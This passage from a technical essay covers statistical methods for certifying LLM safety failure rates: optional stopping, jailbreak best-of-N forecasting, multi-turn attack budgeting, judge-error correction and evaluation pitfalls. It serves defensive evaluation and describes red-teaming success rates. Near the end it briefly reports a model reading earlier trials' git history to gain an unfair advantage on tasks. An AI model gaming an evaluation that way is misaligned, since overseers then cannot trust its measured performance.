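But the posterior probability refers to a different experiment, in which each prompt's risk is drawn at random from the prior. Of the prompts that the evaluator clears at these three points in that experiment, 4.7% to 4.9% have a risk above 10%. Checking more often doesn't raise this share above 5%, because each cleared prompt had at most a 5% posterior probability of having a risk above 10% when the evaluator stopped.

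de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated a well-known simulation of this kind by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. The simulation draws the unknown quantity from the prior and stops when the evidence favours one hypothesis by ten to one, or after 25 observations. The posterior odds then match the frequency with which each hypothesis is true, just as they do without early stopping. de Heide and Grünwald agree with this result but point out that researchers often choose a prior for convenience and don't believe that it describes the world. They therefore ask whether the odds remain accurate at particular values of the unknown quantity. With most default priors, they do not.

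For example, suppose a benchmark has 900 prompts with a risk of 12% and 100 with a risk of 0.1%. The flat prior correctly puts 90% of the probability above 10%, but it spreads that probability evenly up to 100%, whereas the risky prompts are all at 12%. If the evaluator checks once, after 28 trajectories, about 21% of the cleared prompts have a risk of 12%. This share rises to about 30% if the evaluator checks at all three points. When the evaluator cleared each of these risky prompts, the posterior probability that the prompt's risk was above 10% was less than 5%.

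The wrong prior causes the error at the first check, and repeated checking makes it worse. So an evaluator can safely ignore the number of checks only to the extent that the prior resembles the actual mix of risks.

### What an evaluator should want guaranteed

A Bayesian can reply that an evaluator who has finished sampling needs to know how many of the cleared prompts are dangerous. A guarantee for a prompt exactly at the threshold only limits the procedure's error rate on that hypothetical prompt. Under a flat prior, the probability that a risk is exactly 10% is zero, and clearing a prompt at 10.1% does little more harm than clearing one at 9.9%. The guarantee would also require two evaluators with identical records for a prompt to reach different verdicts merely because one of them had planned to continue sampling if the results had been different.

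This reply is convincing when the evaluator has good information about the mix of risks across prompts, such as results from earlier versions of the same model. A hierarchical model can also estimate the mix from the initial batch, but it needs a realistic assumption about the shape of that mix. The reply is weaker for a new benchmark or a substantially changed model, when nobody knows whether many prompts lie just above the threshold. It is also weak if a hostile user can search for prompts that the evaluator wrongly cleared, because an average over all prompts doesn't measure the risk of the ones that user will pick.

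An evaluator can combine a prior with a guarantee that holds under repeated checking by using a *Bayes factor* instead of the posterior probability. A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. One such factor compares a risk spread evenly between 0% and 10% with a risk of exactly 10%. It equals the gambler's wealth in the earlier betting game when the guesses are spread over that range, so waiting until it reaches 20 gives the same 5% guarantee. The evaluator then needs 43 clean trajectories instead of the 28 needed with the posterior probability, and the additional 15 protect against a badly chosen prior.

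Gandenberger gives a Bayesian reason to consider stopping rules even when they don't affect the posterior. In his example, a regulator approves drugs based on company trials. One scientist plans to test a fixed number of patients, while another, who wants approval whether or not the drug works, continues until the results look good or the money runs out. If both collect identical data, the regulator should hold the same beliefs about the drug in either case. But if companies know that the regulator ignores stopping rules, they will choose the rule that gives them the best chance of approval.

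He proves that a regulator who announces a policy in advance may always demand stronger evidence from trials that stop on a good result. The regulator must do so when the extra chance of approving a useless drug, weighted by how likely and how harmful that is, outweighs the extra chance of approving a good one. In that case, refusing such trials is also rational. The same reasoning applies when a developer tests its own model and reports the results to someone else. An evaluator who designs the sampling and bears the consequences of mistakes has no such incentive problem to manage.

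## Prompts with very rare failures

At a 10% threshold, 29 clean trajectories can clear a prompt. An evaluator may want a threshold of 0.1% or lower for a grave harm, such as help with building a weapon. At 0.1%, the zero-failure formula requires 2,995 clean trajectories to clear one prompt, or about 3 million for a benchmark of 1,000 prompts. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 prompts raises this to 9,899 per prompt, or 9.9 million in total.

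Those figures also assume that no prompt fails during testing. A prompt with a risk of 0.01%, a tenth of the threshold, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trajectories. A prompt that fails once takes 4,742 trajectories in total to clear.

### A clean initial batch

After 32 clean trajectories, the upper limit on a prompt's risk is still 8.9%, which is 89 times a threshold of 0.1%. Those trajectories also do little to separate safe prompts from risky ones. A prompt with a 1% risk, ten times the threshold, produces 32 clean trajectories 72% of the time, and a prompt with a 0.01% risk does so 99.7% of the time.

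As with a 1% threshold, the evaluator can flag prompts early but can't clear them. One failure in 32 trajectories is enough to flag a prompt, because it gives a one-sided lower limit of 0.16% on the failure rate, which is above the threshold. Every prompt with no failures remains a candidate, so the evaluator has to spread the top-up almost as thinly as the initial batch.

An evaluator might be tempted to drop the clean prompts anyway and concentrate on those that have failed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts have a risk of 1% and the other 950 have a risk of 0.01%. After 32 trajectories each, about 14 of the 50 have failed, so dropping the clean prompts discards the other 36. If users later send each of those 36 prompts 1,000 times, the model will fail about 360 times. The rarer the failures, the more of the risky prompts this shortcut loses. At a risk of 0.2%, still twice the threshold, it loses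 94% of them. (optstop's safeguard near zero delays stopping for the same reason.)

A budget of 100,000 trajectories could show that the risk is below 0.1% for at most 33 prompts. Spread evenly over all 1,000 prompts, it can support a weaker claim about the whole benchmark. If no trajectory fails, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the average risk is below 0.003%. The 1,000 risks then add up to less than 0.03, so at most 29 prompts can have a risk above 0.1%. The evaluator can't tell which prompts those would be, and a single prompt could still have a risk of 2.9%.

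### Time to the first unsafe reply

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask when the first failure will occur instead of how often failures occur. Their measure, *time-to-unsafe-sampling* (T), is the number of replies the model generates to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one.

If replies are independent, T averages 1/p, and the probability that T is at least t is (1 − p)^(t − 1). A prompt with a 0.1% risk therefore first fails after 1,000 replies on average, but it has a 10% chance of failing within the first 106. T is still well defined even if replies depend on each other, for example because the model sees its earlier replies or an attacker learns from them.

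When failures are rare, the budget usually runs out before the evaluator observes T. After 100 clean replies, the evaluator knows only that T is greater than 100. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a clinical trial ends. Recording T as 100 would make the prompt look riskier than it is, and leaving the prompt out would bias the data toward prompts that fail quickly.

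Davidov and colleagues use the methods of survival analysis to compute a *lower predictive bound*, a number of replies that T should reach at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The procedure is:

1. Generate many replies to a training set of prompts and fit a model that predicts the quantiles of T from a prompt's text. The 10% quantile, for instance, is the number of replies within which the language model would fail in 10% of repeated attempts.
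2. Run a separate calibration set of prompts and estimate how often the first failure comes earlier than the predicted quantile.
3. Choose the highest quantile level at which this share is at most 10%, provided it is also at most 10% at every lower level.
4. For a new prompt, report the predicted quantile at the chosen level.

The last step requires no replies from the language model. Calibration corrects for a poor predictor by lowering or raising the quantile level, so the bound can be valid even when the predictions are inaccurate. It will then be less informative, however.

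### Running costly prompts less often

Calibration can require many replies for the safest prompts. To check a prediction of 10,000 replies, the evaluator may have to generate all 10,000. Stopping at 6,000 without a failure leaves the check unfinished, and going past 10,000 adds nothing. Davidov and colleagues therefore choose at random, with a known probability π, whether to run each calibration prompt up to its predicted number or skip it. They take the predicted number from a quantile level somewhat higher than they expect to need, such as 20%, and cap that number.

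A prompt that does run counts 1/π times, which is inverse-probability weighting again. Large weights make the estimated share of early failures noisy, so the allocation rule minimises the average weight:

minimise the average of 1/π, subject to Σ f · π ≤ B

Here f is the maximum number of replies for a prompt and B is the calibration budget. In the solution, the probability π is proportional to 1/√f, up to a maximum of 1, so a prompt with an f 100 times as large gets a tenth of the probability.

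For example, suppose 500 prompts need up to 100 replies each, another 500 need up to 10,000, and the budget is 550,000. Davidov and colleagues also test a simpler rule that limits every prompt's expected cost to an equal share of the budget, here 550 replies. The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Chance of running a cheap prompt | Chance of running a costly prompt | Weight of a costly prompt | Maximum expected replies |
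|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5,050,000 |
| Equal shares | 100% | 5.5% | 18.2 | 325,000 |
| Lowest average weight | 100% | 10% | 10 | 550,000 |

When every prompt gets an equal share of the generation budget, prompts that need few generations can't use all of theirs. The optimised rule moves the unused part to prompts that need many.

The evaluator has to fix π and f before seeing any of a calibration prompt's replies. Unlike a survivor mask, the rule can't request more replies to a prompt when the first ones look suspicious. It adapts only to the cost predicted from the prompt's text.

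### What the 90% averages over

The guarantee applies to a new prompt drawn at random from the same source as the calibration prompts. With high probability over the data used to build the bound, the first failure on such a prompt comes no earlier than its bound with probability at least 90% minus a margin. This probability averages over both the choice of prompt and the randomness of the replies.

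The 90% coverage guarantee doesn't apply to any particular prompt. If the bounds were always right for 900 prompts in 1,000 and always wrong for the other 100, coverage would still be 90%. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting prompts with especially high or low bounds and assuming that 90% holds within the selected group. An evaluator who cleared every prompt with a high bound would make this mistake. The guarantee can also fail if users start sending different kinds of prompts.

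The margin can be large. With n calibration prompts, a largest weight of γ and a permitted chance δ of an unlucky calibration, it is

√((2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ)/n)

With 20,000 prompts, a largest weight of 10 and δ at 5%, the margin is 17.5 percentage points, so a nominal 90% bound guarantees only 72.5% coverage. If every weight is 1, the margin is 3.2 points.

Measured coverage was much closer to the 90% target. In a simulation with 100,000 artificial prompts, the optimised rule kept coverage near 90% at every budget, with less variation between repetitions than any alternative. The uncalibrated predictions missed the target. Choosing caps at random without regard to the prompt gave coverage far below 90% at small budgets and above it at large ones.

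Davidov and colleagues ran a test on real text with the 99,442 sentences of RealToxicityPrompts. The small model Llama 3.2 1B continued each sentence from its first half, and a toxicity classifier judged the output. The optimised rule again stayed near 90% over five repetitions, and its bounds rose as the budget grew, which made them more informative. The uncalibrated bounds were lower than necessary.

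This experiment took about 30 million replies. Roughly 25 million of them were for the training set, which had 500 replies for each of nearly 50,000 prompts. The calibration budget B doesn't include these. The method therefore suits an evaluator who can reuse the training across a long stream of similar prompts. For a single benchmark of 1,000 prompts, 25 million replies would be more than enough to certify every prompt directly.

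### Tests with several turns

In a multi-turn jailbreak test, an attacker reads each refusal and rewrites the request, so the chance of a failure changes from one turn to the next. Here T is the number of turns. The guarantee of Davidov and colleagues allows for this dependence, but their rule fixes the maximum length of each conversation in advance, so the evaluator can't use the conversation so far to decide whether another turn is worth running.

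*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) presents DAPRO, a method that allocates budget dynamically in multi-turn tests. In general, an evaluator can correct for decisions about whether to continue a conversation if each decision is random with a known probability. Suppose the evaluator continues a conversation past turn 5 with probability 50% and, if it gets that far, past turn 10 with probability 40%. The conversation has a 20% chance of reaching turn 11, so its result there counts five times. The probabilities can depend on what the attacker and the model have written so far, but none can be zero.

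*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) adapts the earlier allocation rule to agents whose tasks arrive one at a time. Its method, PROBE, gives an upper bound on the number of interactions an agent needs to succeed. For each task, the evaluator chooses with a known probability whether to run the agent up to the bound or skip the task, and carries any unused budget forward. PROBE then uses the result to adjust the bounds for later tasks.

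Skipped tasks would normally provide no feedback. PROBE fills the gap with a model's estimate of the chance that the bound was too low, and corrects for errors in that estimate on the tasks that do run. Suppose the estimate is 10% and the evaluator runs a quarter of such tasks. A skipped task counts as 0.1 misses. A task that runs counts as −0.3 if the agent succeeds within the bound and 3.7 if it doesn't. If the true chance of a miss is 20%, the average is

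0.75 · 0.1 + 0.25 · (0.8 · (−0.3) + 0.2 · 3.7) = 0.2

The average equals the true chance however poor the estimate is, though a good estimate makes the feedback less noisy.

Maor Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software engineering, medical document retrieval and instruction following. On the first two, coverage was close to the 90% target, and the bounds were tighter than those of a calibrated baseline, whose coverage was above the target. The guarantee again holds on average over the stream of tasks, and it is loose for short streams. If each task has at least a one in ten chance of running, the allowance for random variation alone is about 25 percentage points after 1,000 tasks. The experiments measured the time to a success, so they don't show how well the method would handle failures that almost never occur.

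### Forecasting many attempts from a few

An evaluator can also make an assumption about how risks vary across prompts and use it to extrapolate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of harmful requests on which an attacker succeeds at least once in N attempts. Their method, SABER, assumes that the attacker's chance of success per attempt follows a Beta(a, b) distribution across requests. The evaluator makes n attempts on every request, fits a and b to the counts, and computes

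share at N ≈ 1 − (1 − share at n) · (n/N)^a

For example, if the attacker succeeds on 40% of requests within 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 76%. Plugging each request's observed rate into 1 − (1 − rate)^N, the obvious alternative, underestimates the growth because it predicts a zero chance of success at any N for requests with no successes so far.

A small a means that many requests have a risk near zero, and the forecast then rises slowly. Going from 80% at 100 attempts to 95% would take 3,200 attempts if a is 0.4 and 400 if a is 1. (Feng and colleagues describe a small a as rapid growth, but their formula implies the opposite.)

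The evaluation of SABER used 159 requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench, three attack methods, two target models and two judges. With 100 attempts per request, SABER forecast the share at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious alternative. The largest error was about six points, when the forecast was 82.5% and the true share was 88.6%. In one of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, ten attempts per request were enough to predict the share at 50 attempts to within 0.3 points.

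The ranking of the attacks also changed with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the letters of a request had a lower success rate than a trained attack on the first attempt, but a higher one by the fifteenth.

SABER allows the number of attempts to vary between requests. However, when Feng and colleagues varied it at random, errors were larger than when every request got the same number of attempts, with the same average budget.

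The assumption most likely to fail is the shape of the Beta distribution near zero, where the evaluator has the least data. Every forecast based on a Beta distribution approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. If a model would never comply with 30% of the requests, the true share of requests it complied with at least once would level off at 70% while the forecast kept rising. All 12 attacks in the tests succeeded on at least 72% of requests within 1,000 attempts, so the results are good evidence about strong attacks but weak evidence about ordinary prompts on which a model hardly ever fails.

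### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A developer often has a version of its model with weaker safety training, in which the same failures are common. In *importance sampling*, the evaluator samples replies from this less safe model and weights each one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the less safe one. Logit path extrapolation instead uses a series of mixtures of the two models.

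Before generating each token, a language model assigns every token a score, called a *logit*. The evaluator runs both models on the same text, takes a weighted average of their scores and samples the next token from the result. Failures become rarer as the original model's share rises. The evaluator measures the failure rate at several shares where failures are frequent enough to count, fits a straight line to the logarithms of the rates, and extends the line to a share of 100%. If the failure rate is 10% at a 60% share and 1% at an 80% share, the predicted rate for the original model is 0.1%.

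One test used the small open model Qwen 3 4B and, as the less safe version, the same model with its internal direction for refusals removed. The test began with 200 harmful HarmBench requests and kept those with no failures in 100 trajectories. The task was to distinguish requests that failed at least once in 100,000 trajectories from those that never did. Extrapolation ranked the requests as accurately as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer trajectories, and it also did better than importance sampling.

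The saving applies to ranking prompts. The predicted rates may not have been accurate enough to tell whether a prompt's failure rate is above or below a threshold, and the method gives no confidence limit that allows for the trend being wrong. The straight-line trend has been observed but not proved.

The method can also mislead if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the original model fails in one way once in 100,000 trajectories and in another way once in 10,000, while the less safe model fails only in the first way. Mixing in the less safe model makes only the first kind of failure more common, so extrapolating the line back to the original model gives a rate of about 1 in 100,000, an eleventh of the true rate. The evaluator also needs access to both models' scores, which users of a commercial model generally don't have.

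### Searching the tree of replies

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) replaces random sampling with a search. All possible replies to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token. The model gives each branch a probability, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its path.

When the search reaches a partial reply that the judge labels harmful, the evaluator adds its probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. The total cannot exceed the true risk, because it includes only harmful replies and counts each one once. If the search finds three separate harmful branches with probabilities of 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.005%, the risk is at least 0.035%. Unlike a confidence limit, this lower bound holds with certainty, and further searching can only raise it.

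The tree is too large to search completely, so Nazeri and colleagues explore the most promising branches first. They average the model's internal activations over 64 harmful replies and over 64 harmless ones, and use the difference between the two averages as a direction associated with harm. The search favours partial replies that are probable and whose activations are close to this direction. If the direction identifies harm poorly, the bound will be low but still correct.

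The method was tested on four prompts about explosives, Wi-Fi hacking and bank robbery. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, so the lower limit of its Clopper-Pearson interval was always zero. The search found harmful replies in almost every setting, but its highest lower bound was only about 0.00013%, or 1 in 750,000, for the bank robbery prompt on Llama 3.2 3B. The sampling interval in that setting extended up to 10%, so the true risk could be almost anywhere between those two figures. The search's bounds prove that the model can fail, but all are far below a 0.1% threshold.

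The proof requires that a harmful partial reply stay harmful whatever follows. A judge that reads complete replies may not meet this requirement, since it could accept a reply that begins with a scam script and then explains how to recognise it. For three of the four prompts, the judge was a list of three words or phrases, which meets the requirement but also counts a refusal as harmful if it mentions one of them. The bound applies only to the sampling settings used in the search, which restricted the model to its 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step.

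The method can't show that a prompt fails less than 0.1% of the time. The evaluator would have to find complete harmless replies whose probabilities add up to more than 99.9%, which is impractical when replies are long and varied.

### A prompt with 0 failures in 100

Suppose a prompt has produced no failures in 100 trajectories and the threshold is 0.1%. The table shows what each approach would add. The predictive bound of 400, the extrapolated rate of 0.02% and the search result of 0.0001% are invented for illustration.

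| Approach | What the evaluator could say | What the evaluator could not say |
|---|---|---|
| Exact one-sided limit | The risk is below 3.0%, with 95% confidence | The risk is below 0.1%, which would take 2,895 more clean trajectories |
| Time-to-unsafe-sampling | This prompt's bound is 400 replies, and such bounds hold for about 90% of new prompts from the same source | This prompt has a 90% chance of reaching 400 replies without a failure |
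| SABER | An attacker will succeed on a certain share of the requests within 1,000 attempts | This request is among the ones that will hold |
| Logit path extrapolation | The predicted risk is 0.02%, so other prompts may deserve attention first | The risk is below 0.1% with a stated confidence |
| Tree search | The risk is at least 0.0001%, so the model can fail | The risk is below 0.1% |

The fitted Beta distribution also gives the probability that the single prompt's risk exceeds a given level, if its 100 trajectories were attack attempts like the others. With a = 0.4 and b = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the probability that the risk exceeds 0.1% is 56%. With a = 0.1 and the same b, it is 17%. The prompt's record is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the evaluator assumes about the other prompts.

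The evaluator can't clear the prompt based on any of these results. Tree search could flag it if the total probability of the harmful branches exceeded 0.1%, and the evaluator could then stop sampling it. Otherwise the prompt stays unresolved, and the evaluator should report it with its upper limit of 3.0%. If there is budget left, extrapolation can help decide which unresolved prompts to sample first, since a wrong ranking wastes trajectories but doesn't produce a false verdict.

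## Judge error, dependence and unequal trajectory costs

The calculations so far assume that the judge's labels are correct, that trajectories on the same prompt are independent, and that every trajectory costs the same. Adding trajectories narrows the confidence interval even when these assumptions are false, so an evaluator can become confident in a wrong verdict.

### A harmless prompt above the threshold

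A judge's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of real failures that the judge labels as failures. Its *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of safe trajectories that it labels as failures. The rate of failures the judge reports is then

s · p + f · (1 − p)

Suppose the threshold is 1%, s is 90% and f is 2%. For a completely harmless prompt, p is zero and the judge still reports a failure rate of 2%. With the expected number of reported failures, the exact one-sided 95% lower limit rises as the evaluator adds trajectories:

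| Trajectories | Reported failures | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1.8% |

After 100 trajectories the prompt usually survives, so the evaluator tops it up. After 1,000, the evaluator has about an 85% chance of flagging it. Further top-ups only bring the estimate closer to 2%.

Missed failures cause the opposite mistake. If s is 80% and f is zero, a prompt with a 12% risk has a reported rate of 9.6%, so with enough trajectories the evaluator will clear it at a 10% threshold.

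False positives also waste budget when f is well below the threshold. In the 1,000-prompt example with τ at 10%, a judge with s at 90% and f at 2% would leave about 500 survivors after the initial batch instead of 84. Each would then get fewer than 140 more trajectories instead of about 810.

### Auditing the judge

To estimate s and f, a person labels a sample of the trajectories that the judge has labelled. The sample must include trajectories that the judge called safe, because reading only the reported failures shows how many of them are real, not f.

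Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests, the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*. For failure rates, it is

p ≈ (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

A reported rate of 2% therefore becomes 0%, and 5% becomes 3.4%. An evaluator who needs only a verdict can move the threshold instead of correcting the rate, as Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) do in *Noisy but Valid*. The threshold for the reported rate becomes τ′ = f + (s − f) · τ, which is 2.88% here, so the harmless prompt's reported rate of 2% now falls below it.

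With the correction, clearing the prompt takes more trajectories. The earlier planning rule gives about 1,940 to distinguish a reported rate of 2% from 2.88%, compared with 299 for a harmless prompt and a perfect judge.

The audit also has its own sampling error. With n trajectories, m₁ audited failures and m₀ audited safe trajectories, Feng, Shen and colleagues declare the risk acceptable at a 5% error rate only if the reported rate is below

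τ′ − 1.645 · √(τ′(1 − τ′)/n + τ² · s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − τ)² · f(1 − f)/m₀)

Only the first term under the square root shrinks as the evaluator adds trajectories. If an audit of 100 failures and 500 safe trajectories estimates s at 90% and f at 2%, the limit cannot exceed 1.86%, so a harmless prompt with a reported rate of 2% will not clear, however many trajectories it gets. The audit would need about 670 safe trajectories before the prompt could clear.

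Feng, Shen and colleagues designed this test to check a model's average failure rate once. An evaluator who applies it to many prompts over several rounds must correct for both the number of prompts and the repeated checks. An error in the audit also shifts the threshold for every prompt in the same direction, so mistakes on different prompts tend to occur together.

Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for dividing the person's labels between safe trajectories and failures when the judge is fairly accurate. With a reported rate of 2%, s at 90% and f at 2%, the rule allots about 22 labels to safe trajectories for every label on a failure, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from f.

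A corrected judge doesn't always give a less variable estimate of the win rate than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. None improved on measuring the win rate directly with the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini did give a less variable estimate on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

#### Reading the reported failures

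At low thresholds, it can be more efficient for a person to check every reported failure on a prompt and count only the real ones. If the person makes no mistakes, this removes the false positives, so the rate of confirmed failures is s · p and the threshold for them is s · τ, or 0.9% in the example. A harmless prompt clears after 332 trajectories, of which the person reads about seven. The evaluator still needs an estimate of s, or a cautious lower limit on it, because nobody reads the failures that the judge missed.

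#### One error rate for every prompt

An evaluator rarely has enough labels to estimate f separately for each prompt. Suppose f is 2% on average but 5% for security questions, because the judge misclassifies ordinary technical advice as an attack. A harmless security question then has a reported rate of 5%. Correcting that rate with the average f gives 3.4%, so the evaluator still flags the question.

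Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same problem when evaluators share one set of judge error rates across models. The correction divides by s − f, so any mismatch in those rates has a larger effect when the judge is poor. With Mistral Large judging answers to biology questions, s − f was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for another. In this case study, a shared correction could confidently favour the less accurate model. Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each model, with confidence intervals, before sharing a correction. An evaluator who shares a correction across prompts could do the same for each topic.

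### Judging again or generating again

An AI judge can label the same reply differently when asked again. Judging a reply several times reduces this noise, but it doesn't show what the tested model would write on another run. If the evaluator judges each of ten replies ten times and finds no failures, the sample size is still 10, and the upper limit on the prompt's risk is 25.9%. Treating the 100 labels as separate trajectories would wrongly lower that limit to 3.0%.

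Repeated judging also fixes only some of the judge's errors. If the judge has an independent 2% chance of error each time it reads a safe reply, a majority vote of three labels reduces f to 0.12%. If it always misreads the same 2% of safe replies, f stays at 2%.

Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, divide a fixed number of judge queries among K existing replies to minimise the largest error in any reply's average score. If the variance σ² of each reply's scores is known, they next query the reply with the largest σ²/n, where n is the number of scores it already has. Each reply's share of the queries ends up proportional to σ², so all the averages have about the same standard error.

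After B queries, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error is at most about

√(2 · Σσ² · ln(2K/δ) / B)

Suppose 100 replies have a score variance of 1 and another 900 have a variance of 0.01, so the variances sum to 109. To reach the same precision, uniform allocation would have to give every reply as many queries as the noisiest ones, which takes about nine times as many queries in total.

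The variances are unknown in practice, so the method, ROBIN-HOOD, first estimates them by querying every reply equally often. It then uses an upper limit on each variance, so that a reply whose first few scores happen to agree isn't neglected.

Saha and colleagues tested it on 1,000 replies from the HelpSteer2 dataset, with two judge models and four qualities such as helpfulness. They collected 30 ratings per reply for each pairing of judge and quality, and simulated new queries by drawing from these ratings. For helpfulness with GPT-4.1 nano as judge, the largest error was 0.265 after 50,000 queries. Under uniform allocation, it was 0.413 after 50,000 queries and still 0.291 after 100,000.

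ROBIN-HOOD had a lower error than uniform allocation at both budgets in all eight combinations. The claim that it needs about half as many queries has weaker support, because at 50,000 queries it matched uniform allocation at 100,000 in only four of the eight. The researchers also tuned the length of the first phase on these experiments, and when that phase used about 11 queries per reply instead of 20, the advantage had almost vanished by 50,000 queries. The proof for unknown variances requires over 350 queries per reply at this scale, which exceeds the whole budget, so the guarantee doesn't cover the experiments.

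The method assumes that the judge's errors average to zero for each reply, so it estimates the judge's average score precisely but does not correct any bias in it. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices and variances. If two judges are unbiased, one that costs ten times as much per query is worth using only on replies where its variance is less than a tenth of the other's.

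### Trajectories that aren't independent

A cache saves money by returning a stored reply when the same request is repeated. Careless caching can therefore replace independent trajectories with copies of a single one. If a prompt has a 30% risk, the chance that 32 independent trajectories are all clean is about 1 in 90,000, but the chance that 32 copies of one trajectory are all clean is 70%.

The evaluation framework Inspect normally prevents this. According to AISI's *Caching*, it stores replies by repeat number as well as by prompt and settings, so each repeat gets its own reply. The evaluator can turn this protection off, or accidentally bypass it by launching a top-up as a new evaluation in which the repeats start again from 1. With the cache on, Inspect would then return the earlier replies.

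For example, a prompt with one failure in 32 trajectories needs 14 more without a failure to clear at 10%. If the top-up copies the first 14 trajectories and the failure was among the last 18, the prompt clears with no new evidence. Numbering the top-up trajectories from 33 avoids this.

Random seeds can cause the same problem. In vLLM, software for running open models, the seed defaults to 0, so separate runs give consistent results even at temperatures above zero. An evaluator who restarts the software to generate more trajectories may repeat earlier ones. Using a new seed for each round prevents this.

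Agents can also affect each other through a shared environment. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the git history (the record of code changes) from previous trials. Runs that share limited memory can also fail together. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of results makes the average of 32 trajectories as noisy as the average of about eight independent ones. Each trajectory should therefore start in a clean environment.

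A crashed run needs its own label, because a judge could otherwise count it as safe. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of runs on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under strict resource limits, and 0.5% with no limits. The success rate differed by six percentage points between the two settings.

### Changes between rounds

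Top-ups run later than the initial batch, sometimes by days. A developer may update the model in that time without changing its name, so AISI recommends using names that specify the exact version. Anthropic has also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect.

If an update raises a survivor's risk from 8% to 12%, its combined count mixes two risks. optstop's Bayesian intervals have the same weakness, since they assume that the order of the runs carries no information. It is worse if a cleared prompt's risk rises, because the evaluator never samples that prompt again and so won't notice.

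To check for drift, the evaluator can repeat a small sample of prompts in every round, including those already discarded. It is best to choose the sample at random before the initial batch. Discarded prompts usually had no failures in that batch, so comparing them with their earlier results would suggest an increase in failures even if nothing had changed.

In the 1,000-prompt example, a batch that repeats 100 random prompts 32 times each uses 3,200 trajectories. Without drift, each batch would contain about 82 failures, and the difference between two batches would have a standard deviation of about 10. If the failure risk of the safest prompts rose from 0.1% to 1%, the second batch would contain about 26 more failures. The evaluator would probably notice that increase, but a change on a few prompts could go undetected.

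Judges can change too. Evaluators can distinguish this from a change in the tested model by running the current judge on stored replies from the initial batch, because those replies have not changed.

### Paying by the token

A budget measured in trajectories counts a short refusal the same as a two-hour agent run. Because trajectories differ in price, an easy prompt can cost more than a hard one. For example, clearing an agent task with 29 clean runs at $5 each costs $145. With a 10% threshold, a chat prompt with an 8% risk needs about 1,260 trajectories, which cost $12.60 at one cent each.

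When the evaluator can't afford to resolve every prompt, cost affects which ones to resolve first, but not how much evidence each verdict requires. To get the most verdicts, the evaluator should start with the prompts that have the lowest expected total cost, including the judge's fees. But this leaves expensive agent tasks unresolved, and those may be the most dangerous.

For a benchmark average, the best number of trajectories per prompt is proportional to √(p(1 − p)/c), where p is the prompt's risk and c is the cost of one trajectory. If two prompts have the same risk but one costs 100 times as much per trajectory, the costlier one should get a tenth as many trajectories.

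### Stopping when enough runs have finished

Suppose a prompt has a 10% risk of failure, safe trajectories take one minute and failures take ten. The evaluator starts 100 trajectories at once and, to save time, stops as soon as 80 have finished. About 90 are safe, and these finish first, so the evaluator records 80 safe trajectories and no failures, calculates an upper limit of 3.7% on the risk and clears the prompt. This bias arises even if nobody looks at a label before stopping, unlike the bias from stopping on failure counts.

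A fixed deadline has a similar effect. Suppose many machines each run trajectories one after another, and the evaluator pools those that finish in time. With a ten-minute deadline, a failure finishes only if it is the first trajectory on its machine, so each machine completes an average of 0.1 failures and 5.9 safe trajectories.

| Rule | Average reported risk |
|---|---|
| Start 100 and wait for all of them | 10% |
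| Start 100 and stop when 80 have finished | About 0% |
| Pool everything finished within 10 minutes | 1.7% |
| Pool everything finished within 60 minutes | 8.7% |

Averaging the machines' separate failure rates gives an expected result of 10% with the ten-minute deadline. But with a nine-minute deadline, no failure finishes, and both calculations give 0%. *Bias Properties of Budget Constrained Monte Carlo Simulations* (Glynn and Heidelberger, 1990) shows that the bias in one machine's average shrinks faster than 1/t as the deadline t grows. Their *Analysis of Parallel Replicated Simulations Under a Completion Time Constraint* adds that if run lengths have no upper limit, at least some machines must be allowed to run past any fixed deadline.

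If failures are shorter than safe runs, the bias is reversed and the evaluator overestimates the risk. In both cases, the evaluator can avoid the bias by deciding which trajectories count before starting them and letting them all finish. The same applies under a token budget, since dropping the run in progress when the tokens run out tends to remove long runs.

When a time limit is unavoidable, the evaluator should report unfinished trajectories separately. If 80 trajectories are clean and 20 are unfinished, the prompt is unresolved at a 10% failure threshold, because counting the unfinished ones as safe would clear it and counting them as failures would flag it.

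### What to record

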